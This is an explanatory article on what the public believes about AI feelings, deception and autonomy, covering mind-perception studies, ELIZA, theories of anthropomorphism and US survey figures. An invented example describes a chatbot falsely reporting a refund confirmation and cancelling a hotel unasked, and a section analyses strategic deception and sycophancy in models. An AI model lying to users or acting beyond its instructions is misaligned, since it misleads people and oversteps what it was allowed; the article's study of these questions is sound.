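# What the public believes about AI consciousness, deception and autonomy, and where those beliefs come from

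## Expecting machines to feel, deceive or act on their own

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, recognising images or planning a route. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots have been the kind of AI many people know best. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to produce language. Engineers call such a model an AI agent when someone gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and leaves it to carry out a task.

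Many people expect AI systems to have feelings, to lie or to do things nobody asked for. These are separate beliefs, but they are easy to treat as one because the rebellious machine of science fiction does all three. A person can hold one without the others, as an invented example will show.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot with access to her email to claim a refund for a cancelled train. It replies that it is sorry she had such a miserable day. It falsely says that the rail company has confirmed the refund, and adds that it has cancelled her hotel because she won't need it.

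She shows the message to some friends. Anna thinks the chatbot felt sorry when it apologized. She blames the false line about the refund on a mix-up, and the hotel on some setting her friend forgot about. Ben thinks the program feels nothing, but he is sure it made up the confirmation to stop her from asking again. Carla thinks the message is just garbled, with no feeling or lie behind it. The hotel bothers her, though, because nobody told the program to touch it. Each friend holds one of the expectations and can consistently reject the others.

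These beliefs partly overlap in one way, because Ben cannot believe the chatbot lied without believing it has some sort of goal. He need not believe that it has feelings or can work unsupervised, since a lie needs only a single reply.

### Agency and experience

Psychologists use the term mind perception for judgements, like Anna's, that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Researchers had generally assumed that such judgements vary along a single scale, from no mind to a full mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested that assumption in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*.

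The study used 13 characters: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Visitors to a website saw a picture and a short description of each. Kismet was described as one of a new class of "sociable" robots that pick up social signals and respond with gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. Some visitors chose one of 18 mental capacities and compared the characters on it two at a time, judging, for example, whether a five-year-old girl is more able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. They answered on a five-point scale that had "both equally" in the middle and "much more" of the capacity for one character or the other at each end. Other visitors compared the characters on a personal judgement instead, such as which one they liked more. Each survey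 covered all 78 possible pairs, and 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

The researchers averaged the answers for each capacity, which gave 13 scores, one per character. They then looked at which capacities' scores rose and fell together. Characters that scored high on hunger nearly always scored high on fear, but hunger scores poorly predicted self-control scores. Principal components analysis finds how few underlying scales would reproduce all of these correlations. A scale's eigenvalue measures how much variation it explains, in units of one capacity, and a common rule of thumb is to keep only scales with an eigenvalue above 1. Two scales met this standard, one with an eigenvalue of 15.85, or 88% of the variation across the 18 capacities, and the other with 1.46, or 8%.

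Hunger, fear, pain and pleasure correlated most strongly with the larger scale, which the researchers named experience, the capacity to feel. Self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought correlated with the other, which they named agency, the capacity to plan, decide and control oneself.

The percentages are lopsided because the 18 capacities usually rise and fall together. Adults were rated higher than frogs on nearly all of them, for example, and a single scale from less mind to more would have got most of the ratings roughly right. The smaller scale is still needed because a single scale would misplace some characters. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that respondents saw the infant as having feelings but not being accountable for its actions, and God as accountable but without feelings. The two scales also relate to different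 moral judgements. Across the 13 characters, how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency.

Kismet, like God and unlike the infant, ranked higher on agency than on experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents placed its agency between that of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman's. Because respondents only compared characters with each other, the results can rank a robot below a frog but cannot show whether anyone thought the robot felt anything at all. The respondents were also volunteers who had followed links from psychology websites, rather than a representative sample recruited or weighted to match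 a population. Gray and colleagues report that 64% were women and 78% were white.

In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012), people who were told that a machine had feelings did not also credit it with agency, or vice versa. The study gave 45 people a description of an imaginary supercomputer. Some read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, some that it could plan ahead and act independently, and the rest only that it was very powerful. On a five-point scale, readers of the emotional version rated its experience at 4.53 and its agency at 1.83, the same agency rating as in the plain version. Readers of the planning version rated its agency at 3.97 and its experience at 1.03, no higher than in the plain version. The group was small, and the high ratings are less informative than the lack of effect on the other capacity, because people who have just read that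 a computer feels fear will naturally agree that it does.

People also distinguish between doing (agency) and feeling (experience) when they judge real products. Ladak and colleagues had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems from 0 to 100. Jennie, a robotic puppy, scored highest on experience (16.87, still far below an ant) and lowest on agency (21.85). Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest on agency at 39.42, about the same as a chicken. Participants had read that Cicero can "use deceptive strategies", yet they credited it with hardly any feeling. The gap between agency and experience has persisted since chatbots arrived. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum. Before talking to a companion chatbot, participants rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and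 2.31 for experience on a seven-point scale.

The claim that there are exactly two dimensions is less certain. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, objected that many of the 2007 capacities belonged almost equally to both scales, and that agency combined different kinds of capacities. With a longer list of capacities, he found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and what he called reality interaction (perceiving, remembering, communicating). Experiments with robots have had mixed results. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* again found two factors, but morality was grouped with experience. One experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* found three factors before the researchers imposed two. In most of this work, feeling remains a separate dimension,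 while agency tends to split. So someone who thinks a chatbot remembers and communicates does not necessarily think it has a will or a conscience, even if a researcher classes all of these as agency.

Consciousness is the hardest item on the original list to interpret. Philosophers usually call a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Gray and colleagues explained it to respondents as "having experiences and being aware of things", and found it was tied almost equally to experience (a loading of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match) and to agency (0.69). A person who calls a chatbot conscious may therefore mean that it can suffer, or only that it keeps track of what is going on. Survey researchers often ask instead about sentience, which strictly means the capacity for good or bad feelings, though many people use the word loosely to mean consciousness.

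Experts still disagree about whether any current AI system is conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with two Google researchers among its four authors, examines two arguments against the view that language models have minds. One is that the models' apparent abilities fail when someone changes a task slightly. The other is that the way a model came about explains its behaviour without any need for a mind. The paper argues that neither is decisive. It defends attributing beliefs and desires to models under certain conditions, but urges more caution about consciousness. Researchers can measure what the public believes without settling this dispute, and those beliefs affect how people treat chatbots even if the beliefs are false.

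### Errors, misleading design and strategic deception

Ben accused the chatbot of lying, but a false sentence looks the same whatever produced it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that wrongly tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may have lacked the facts and produced a plausible sentence, the kind of error that engineers call a hallucination. It may have had the facts but agreed with the user anyway, because developers had trained it on human feedback that rewarded agreement over accuracy. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve.

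Only the last of these is strategic deception, which means causing a false belief in someone because doing so serves a goal. Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the person as a way to advance it, and chose the false output for that reason. A single message can't provide all of this evidence, but researchers can vary the incentives to see whether the falsehoods appear and disappear with them, read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, compare its stated intentions with its later actions, or probe its internal states. Ben could start by checking whether the chatbot also invents confirmations when nobody is likely to complain.

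A product's design can also mislead, and any goal behind it then belongs to people. A company may have put the apology in the message because it found that customers like sympathetic wording. If Anna wrongly believes the program is sorry, she has misjudged the product and the company may have profited, but the program need not have schemed. A small change in what people see can shift such impressions. Gray and Wegner showed people 12 seconds of video of a robot named Kaspar, filmed either from behind, with its wiring in view, or with its humanlike face visible. Viewers who saw the face rated its capacity to feel at 1.71 out of 5, against 1.30 from those who saw the wiring, and the two groups hardly differed in how they rated its agency. The chatbot that agrees about the supplement is a similar case, because the developers' choice of what to reward helped produce the flattery, even if no developer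 wrote it in.

Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define "deception". Shi and colleagues apply the word to any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. They include hallucination, which they place at the low end of a spectrum of goal-directedness. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) do not require intention either, but they do require that the recipient act reasonably on the resulting belief in a way that actually or potentially benefits the system. They exclude hallucination because it brings the system no such benefit. If an AI makes up a reference for a student's essay, that is deception only under the first definition, so any figure for how often AI deceives people depends on which definition the researcher used.

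### Autonomy and disobedience

Autonomy means pursuing a goal over many steps without human direction at each step, and a system can do this without disobeying anyone. The 14 systems in the ratings by Ladak and colleagues included two examples: the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner that finds its way around furniture without help, and AgentGPT, a program that breaks an instruction into subtasks and works through them. Participants gave AgentGPT more agency than the Roomba, so they evidently meant more by agency than working unattended. A system can also disobey without being autonomous, as a chatbot does when it refuses a request in a single reply, for good reasons or bad.

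The chatbot in the example went beyond its instructions but didn't break any. The same cancellation would have been disobedience if the woman had written "leave the hotel alone", and part of the job if she had asked the chatbot to sort out the whole trip. Someone who expects AI to "act on its own" may have any of these cases in mind, or may mean that the machine will choose its own goals. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of US adults that separated some of these ideas, with different questions on how far language models can decide their own goals, keep to goals that are safe for humans, and seek power.

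### Believing, thinking possible and worrying

Survey questions about the same idea can also measure different attitudes to it. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether any AI systems that exist now "are sentient", they were measuring a belief about the present. Respondents could agree that AI "may be harmful" to people in the USA if they thought harm was merely possible, but to agree that AI "is likely to cause human extinction", they had to think extinction was probable. Researchers have to ask separately how much a prospect worries people, because worry need not follow from these beliefs. Nervous fliers know that crashes are rare, and a person may be quite sure that AI agents already take steps nobody asked for and find this convenient.

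Even careful researchers can conflate believing that AI may cause harm with feeling threatened by it. Anthis and colleagues used agreement that AI "may be harmful" to gauge how threatened people felt, and in 2023 about 70% agreed that it may be harmful to people in the USA. Those respondents agreed only that harm is possible, so the figure doesn't show that most Americans fear AI.

Averages can be misread in a similar way. On a slider from 0 to 100, respondents that year rated AI's capacity for having feelings at 36.5 on average. That is an average rating, not the percentage who believed AI has feelings, since a hesitant person may move the slider a third of the way without believing it. When the researchers asked directly whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes and 39% said they were not sure.

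## Theories of why people see minds in machines

People saw minds in things much simpler than chatbots long before anyone ran a survey about sentient AI. Some theories attribute this to how the object behaves, others to the observer's needs, such as a lonely person's need for company, and others to what people have picked up from films, television and news. Several of these theories could be true at once, but they make different predictions about who will see a mind in a machine, and when.

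### Moving shapes and typed replies

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which cardboard cut-outs of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The large triangle hit the small one until it stopped against a wall, followed the disc around inside the rectangle and, after the other two had left, broke the rectangle's sides.

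The researchers asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one wrote almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others described the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two saw birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

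The researchers told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people. Their answers show how tightly the movements constrained the story. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc entered the "house" out of fear or for protection. Because of the instructions, these answers can't show that anyone sees the shapes as people unprompted. When 44 other students watched the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories, including one in which the large triangle was a man at the mercy of Fate, varied too much for the researchers to tally.

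Heider and Simmel suggested that people make sense of a series of movements by looking for causes, and that a person with a motive can explain many movements at once. For example, two shapes might arrive together, leave together and both have trouble with a third. All of this makes sense if the two are a couple and the third is jealous. On this theory, people see a mind because of the timing and direction of movement, and nearly everyone should do so within minutes, even without a face or language. A robot vacuum cleaner should therefore seem to have a mind when it backs away from a cat but not when it is standing in its dock.

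The students may not have believed that the cardboard was angry. The researchers themselves used words like "fight" and "chase" to summarize the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a similar readiness in people who communicated only through text. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, and tried that keyword's templates until one fitted. One template fitted any sentence in which "me" came somewhere after "you", such as "It seems that you hate me". The program kept the words between "you" and "me", swapped the pronouns and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

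Ranking keywords made some replies look perceptive. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" could outrank "I", and the program would then ask who in particular the user was thinking of. That insight came from Weizenbaum, who had guessed that people who say "everybody" usually mean someone specific. If the program found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on" or brought up something the user had mentioned earlier.

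Weizenbaum (1966) reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it.

Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA seemed to understand its users mostly because of what they assumed about it. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist who hears about a boat trip can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose and credits the listener with knowledge and insight. This impression survives odd replies as long as the patient can find excuses for them, but it may collapse when the excuses become too elaborate. A simple program should therefore seem most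 intelligent where vague replies are normal, and less so when people talk to it freely. Weizenbaum did find that ELIZA's replies quickly got worse when a user stopped acting like a patient.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, concluded that the illusion of understanding was easy to create. He thought this was dangerous because people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about ELIZA and its legacy, quotes his later recollection of being "startled" at how deeply people became emotionally involved with the program, and his claim that short exposures could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant is now called the ELIZA effect.

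The evidence in the two papers does not clearly support the word "delusional". Weizenbaum did not say how many people used ELIZA or how many it fooled. He also told newcomers to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role, so a user who confided in the program may just have been following instructions. His secretary may have wanted privacy for the same reason people want it when writing a diary, especially as the program left a paper record of the conversation.

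### Habit, prediction and the need for company

Weizenbaum expected a program to stop seeming magical once people understood how it worked. The communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass studied responses that persist even when people have this knowledge. In the 1990s, in work that became known as "computers are social actors", they argued that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are people.

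In one such experiment, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. Yet participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. Nass and his colleagues attributed the behavior to habit. They argued that language, turn-taking or a familiar role such as teacher triggers a social rule people have followed all their lives, and that people follow it before considering whether it applies.

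Expertise should therefore make little difference, and people's behavior should differ from what they say they believe. The secretary could have asked for privacy because people usually do so before a personal conversation. The theory is also limited in what it can explain about beliefs, because someone can thank a chatbot out of habit and still sincerely answer in a survey that it has no feelings. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), a paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, allows that people may be unable to shake the feeling that they are talking to someone conscious, even after they have rationally rejected the idea, as happens with some illusions.

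People also deliberately attribute beliefs to machines because it helps them predict what the machines will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and his standard example is a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from complete knowledge of its program, but hardly anyone can do either during a game. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, work out its best move, and expect that move.

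Someone using the method first treats the system as rational, then works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and finally predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Ben, who thought the chatbot had invented a refund confirmation to stop his friend from asking again, could use the method to predict that it will invent more confirmations whenever she complains.

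If people attribute beliefs to machines in order to predict them, they should do so when a machine's behaviour is complicated but directed at some goal, and stop when they know an easier way to predict it, as most people do with a toaster. This method has much more to do with agency than with experience, because supposing that a chess computer enjoys winning doesn't help a player predict its moves. That fits the ratings of Cicero, the Diplomacy program that people credited with fairly high agency and hardly any feeling. Dennett also claimed that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well really does have beliefs, which is a claim about what minds are rather than about why people see them.

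In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that are not human. They were trying to explain why some people see more mind than others in the same machine, which neither habit nor prediction explains. In their theory, people know far more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. They use it as a first guess, then correct the guess if they know enough about the thing and care enough to think it over. A child, or an adult who has never learned how chatbots work, should therefore attribute more mind to a chatbot than an engineer does.

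Comșa makes the related suggestion that people might see consciousness in particular because language, attention and introspection accompany conscious experience in human life. The association is so close that denying experience to something that shows signs of these traits can feel like denying one's own. Research has shown that consciousness does not always occur together with each of these traits, but people may go on associating them.

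The other two factors are motives. One is the need to understand and predict one's surroundings, which should lead people to see more mind in a machine that surprises them or that they have to control. The other is the need for company, which should lead lonely people to see more mind in whatever is available to talk to. Loneliness has no special role in Dennett's method or in the habits described by Reeves and Nass, so evidence that it leads people to see more mind in machines would favour the three-factor theory. Evidence from a survey of chatbot users would be harder to interpret, because lonely people may also use companion chatbots more.

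The need to predict in the three-factor theory resembles the intentional stance, but the two theories have different implications for a machine that behaves erratically. Suppose a printer jams at random. Assuming that it has beliefs and goals doesn't help anyone predict the next jam, so someone who takes the intentional stance only where it works should stop taking it toward the printer. On the three-factor theory, the jams frustrate the owner's need for an explanation, which makes the owner more likely to attribute a mind to the printer. Experimenters can test this by varying how predictable a machine is, along with its appearance and the way it talks.

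### Beliefs learned from other people

Most of these theories involve a person watching or using a particular machine. They explain less about why someone who has never used a chatbot is sure that AI will turn on its makers. That person must have got the idea elsewhere.

Cultivation is the hypothesis that long exposure to a medium's recurring themes shifts people's beliefs about the real world towards those themes. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television violence. Crime is much more common on television than in most neighbourhoods, so on this theory heavy viewers come to think the real world is more dangerous than it is. The effect is supposed to build up over many different programmes, so no single one has to be persuasive. Gerbner's group also expected heavy viewing to make the beliefs of people from different backgrounds more alike,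 because they were all seeing the same themes.

Applied to AI, cultivation theory predicts that people's beliefs depend on how much they watch over the years and extend to machines they have never encountered. If most stories about AI are about rebellion, heavy viewers should expect AI to rebel, even if they don't expect it to have feelings. Critics of the original research pointed out that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in other ways, such as living in areas with more crime. This problem is worse for science fiction, since people who already find conscious machines plausible may choose to watch more films about them. Researchers who test the theory have to separate the effect of watching from these existing differences between viewers.

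A single story may also be enough to shape people's beliefs about machines if it gives them a model of something unfamiliar. Someone who meets a talking computer may think of HAL 9000 from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which speaks politely, misleads the crew and kills most of them. The real computer resembles HAL only in speaking politely, but the person assumes it shares HAL's other traits. This would explain why people so easily conflate feeling, lying and disobedience.

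If this is right, people's expectations should depend on which story comes to mind. A viewer of *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, may expect a chatbot to love him and then leave, and may not worry that it will kill anyone. The amount of viewing should matter less than it does in cultivation theory, and a few weeks with a real chatbot should weaken expectations taken from fiction, because direct experience is a better guide. Real machines also influence stories. *The Limits of Computation* treats ELIZA as an inspiration for popular ideas of what computers could become, with HAL and the operating system in *Her* as examples.

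### Whether it is a mistake

An explanation of why people attribute minds to language models doesn't settle whether those people are wrong, because people can have poor reasons for a true belief.

One argument that people are wrong to see minds in language models is based on how the models are trained. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, whose argument Grzankowski and colleagues examine, hold that a model's text expresses no intention to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, the reader supplies any meaning, as Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users did. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point with an ant that happens to trace a picture of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to depict anyone.

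The argument from training is strongest when applied to consciousness. Models are trained on text full of people describing what they feel, so they will learn to produce such descriptions whether or not they feel anything. Even Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this is plausibly a complete explanation of why models can report experiences.

Comșa is agnostic about whether AI can be conscious but objects to saying that a chatbot "knows" or "thinks". Such words can make a chatbot look more like a person than it is, and can discourage researchers from looking for ways it works differently from a person. Comșa also suggests that a chatbot could answer questions about its own consciousness without the word "I", since it is confusing for a program to use "I" while denying that it has a self.

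Many people who use these words mean them only as shorthand. A programmer who says that an AI agent "thinks the file exists" is telling a colleague to expect it to try to open the file, and may have no opinion on whether it has thoughts. Heider and Simmel's "fight" between triangles was the same kind of shorthand. It is harmless among people who understand it, but someone overhearing the programmer could easily take it literally.

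Others think the literal reading is sometimes correct. Weizenbaum, despite his worries about ELIZA, gave an early argument for this in his 1967 paper. He wrote that nobody understands another person completely, because that would require sharing the other person's whole life. People say they understand each other when they understand well enough for some purpose, and he argued that a machine could understand in the same limited sense.

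Grzankowski and colleagues defend a similar position about belief. They take one account from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a belief is an internal state that represents something as true and has the right effects on behaviour. A system could have such states without feeling anything. They answer the argument from training by pointing out that predicting the next word can itself require reasoning, for example to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". They also argue that describing a model as only multiplying matrices doesn't show that it has no beliefs, just as describing a person's neurons doesn't show that the person has none.

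Grzankowski and colleagues respond to the objection that models fail when someone changes a task slightly. They argue that people make comparable mistakes. For example, many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. A few failures therefore don't rule out understanding, but this comparison doesn't show that any model understands. Researchers would still have to find internal states that play the role of beliefs to establish that a model has beliefs, even in Fodor's sense.

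Grzankowski and colleagues also give some weight to the fact that so many people talk about chatbots as having beliefs. They treat this as evidence about what the word "belief" covers, which critics can defeat by explaining why people would be mistaken. The psychological theories therefore matter to the philosophical dispute. The way people talk is very weak evidence if they credit chatbots with beliefs mainly because they are lonely or remember HAL, but stronger evidence if they do it because it helps them predict what a chatbot will do next.

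### Where the predictions differ

Most of these theories are older than modern chatbots, so several of the predictions below extend them to machines their inventors never saw.

| Theory | Who should attribute more mind | To which machines | After what exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives read into movement | Nearly everyone | Machines that seem to chase, avoid or push things | A few minutes of watching |
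| Users filling in the gaps (ELIZA) | People who assume a purpose behind vague replies | Programs in a role where vague replies are normal | A short conversation, with less effect once the user leaves the script |
| Intentional stance | People who must predict a machine and have no easier way to do it | Complicated machines that pursue a goal consistently | Enough use to find that the predictions work |
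| Computers as social actors | Nearly everyone, including experts, but in their manners more than their stated beliefs | Machines that use language or fill a human role | Immediate, and knowledge should not remove it |
| Three-factor theory | People who know little about the machine, need to control it or are lonely | Humanlike or unpredictable machines | First contact, with less effect as people learn how it works |
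| Cultivation | Heavy viewers, whatever their background | AI in general, with the traits that stories repeat | Years of recurring themes |
| Stories as ready-made models | People who know a vivid story and little about real AI | Machines that resemble the one in the story | One memorable story, with less effect after direct use |

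## Surveys on whether AI feels or is conscious

Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has asked American adults whether any existing AI is sentient, and each time between 17% and 20% have said yes. Other researchers have reported a figure of 67% for ChatGPT alone. The two groups of researchers asked different people different questions, which could explain most of the gap.

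### Four rounds of the same question

In the institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, researchers ask people whether they think "any robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient, with the options yes, no and not sure. Respondents also see a definition of sentience, "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering" (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*).

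That is the strict sense of the word, so a respondent who applies it will not say yes merely because a chatbot can follow a conversation. The definition of "robots/AIs" is much looser and covers robots, programs that solve problems and virtual copies of human brains, including ones that may exist only in the future.

For *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) recruited respondents from several commercial survey panels and balanced each sample against the US census on age, gender, race or ethnicity, income and education. They corrected the remaining imbalances by weighting. If a sample had too few people without a degree, for example, each of them counted for slightly more, and the researchers repeated this for each characteristic until the whole sample matched the census. The margin of error was about three percentage points. The samples may still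 differ from the public, because panel members have signed up to take surveys and weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody measured.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 18% | 43% | 38% |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 19% | 42% | 39% |
| May–July 2023 (supplement) | 1,099 | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 17% | 45% | 38% |

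The last row is unweighted, but that sample already matched the census closely. The differences between rounds are small enough to be chance, so there is no sign of a trend. This is surprising because the first round ended months before Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Close to a fifth of Americans already thought sentient AI existed, and neither event visibly changed that share.

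Some people may have given up the belief after trying a chatbot while others acquired it, leaving the total unchanged. The researchers cannot tell from AIMS whether this happened, because they recruit new people for each round. The institute published the latest answers in February 2026, but they are almost two years old and may not describe how people see the chatbots they use now.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 2021 and 2023 results on 93 items and combined scores and found significant changes in only nine. After ChatGPT's release, people were more inclined to see minds in existing AI, and in particular to think that it can reason analytically, but they were not noticeably more likely to call it sentient. This is what one would expect if people judge agency and experience separately.

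### ChatGPT and "any AI"

In the 2023 supplement, a one-off addition to the main survey, the researchers asked, "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?" 10% said yes, 53% said no, and the rest were not sure. Of the same respondents, 20% said that some existing AI was sentient, so at least half of that 20% did not say so of ChatGPT, the best-known AI at the time.

Nobody asked these respondents which AI they meant. They may have been thinking of a humanoid robot they had seen on television, or of something they suspect a company is hiding. The definition mentioned virtual copies of human brains, which may have encouraged some of them to say yes. Respondents have many more reasons to say yes to a question about any AI than to a question about one product, so the 17% from 2024 is a poor guide to how many people think their own chatbot has feelings.

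The supplement also provides evidence about what people mean when they credit a language model with a mind. Respondents rated how much current models had each of 14 capacities. Pauketat and colleagues then grouped the capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, much as Gray, Gray and Wegner had done in 2007, and found three clusters. One consisted of having feelings and experiencing emotions. Another consisted of seeking power, having motivations and deciding one's own goals. The largest combined thinking skills with social ones, and ratings for being friendly with humans were much more closely related to ratings for thinking analytically than to ratings for having feelings. A user who describes ChatGPT as friendly is therefore probably not claiming that it feels anything.

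Self-awareness fitted none of the clusters well, with loadings of 0.39 on the thinking and social cluster, 0.38 on the cluster about goals and power, and 0.25 on feelings. "Consciousness" was similarly ambiguous in the 2007 study. A pollster who asks whether AI is "self-aware" may therefore get quite different answers from one who asks whether it can suffer. In this survey, respondents who saw more mind in language models also tended to see AI as less threatening.

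### Volunteers on Prolific

Much of the research on how people see minds in machines uses Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Prolific is fast and cheap, and its "Representative Sample" option sets quotas for age, sex, race or ethnicity and political affiliation. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) tested how well Prolific could replace their usual sample. In late 2024 they gave the AIMS questionnaire to both their usual sample and 1,510 Americans recruited through that option.

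In the Prolific sample, 11% said that sentient AI exists, 64% said it does not and 25% were not sure. In the representative sample, 17% said it exists, 45% said it does not and 38% were not sure. With this many people, the six-point difference in the share who said it exists is too large to put down to chance.

The volunteers were more sceptical than the representative sample about today's AI, but more of them thought AI could one day be sentient (41%, compared with 35%).

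The volunteers were more familiar with AI than the representative sample, as 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29%. They were also more educated, more liberal and less religious. The researchers checked whether such differences could account for the gap between the two groups and found that they could not.

Their check used a combined score for how much mind people see in current AI. The representative sample averaged 45.6 and the Prolific sample 40.6. The researchers estimated how each characteristic was related to the score, then calculated the gap that the samples' different make-up should have produced. People with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it, and the Prolific sample had more such people. Based on all the measured characteristics, the Prolific sample should have scored about two points higher than the representative sample. It scored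 five points lower, so something other than the differences in those characteristics must account for about seven points.

This suggests that neither weighting the responses nor inviting only volunteers who rarely use AI would correct the problem. The researchers didn't measure whatever makes people on Prolific different. In this case, a researcher who relied on Prolific would have missed about a third of the people who think sentient AI exists, and would have concluded that the public is much more certain than it is.

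Experiments on volunteers are less vulnerable to sampling bias. If a researcher randomly shows half of the volunteers a chatbot with a face and the other half the same chatbot without one, the comparison is fair because both halves come from the same pool. The size of the effect may still differ in the wider population, because people who are sure that AI feels nothing are more common on Prolific and may be harder to sway than people who are undecided.

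### How 67% and 17% can both be right

The University of Waterloo announced that two-thirds of people surveyed think AI tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness". The figure comes from *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, a 2024 study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming. They surveyed 300 US adults, and 67% rated ChatGPT above the bottom of the scale, which the researchers counted as giving it at least some possibility of being conscious.

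Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's capacity to feel from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as a person).

- 33 people choose 0.
- 12 people choose 5. They are all but certain that it feels nothing, but don't want to be dogmatic about it.
- 38 people have no firm view and choose 30.
- 17 people think that it does feel, and choose 80.

Suppose the same 100 people are asked whether the chatbot can feel, and can answer yes, no or not sure. The 33 who chose 0 say no, and so do the 12 who chose 5, because in ordinary conversation five out of a hundred amounts to a no. The result is 45% no, 38% not sure and 17% yes, which are the percentages AIMS found in 2024.

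The result depends on which answers are counted, even when nobody changes their mind. Counting everyone who rated AI above 0 gives 67%, while counting only those who say that it feels something gives 17%. Fifty of the 67 people who rated it above 0 would not say that it feels anything.

Colombatto nevertheless said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". A count of people who won't rule out AI consciousness doesn't support this, because many of them may still think it unlikely.

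The answer format may not explain the whole difference. Colombatto and Fleming asked about ChatGPT, so the closer comparison is with the 10% who called ChatGPT sentient in the AIMS supplement. If everyone who answered "yes" or "not sure" in that survey would have rated ChatGPT above the bottom of a scale, that would account for about 47% of respondents. The remaining 20 points would have to come from people who say no but avoid the lowest rating, like the 12 in the example, or from some difference between the studies, which used different samples. Colombatto and Fleming's 67% could also easily be off by five points in either direction, because they had only 300 respondents.

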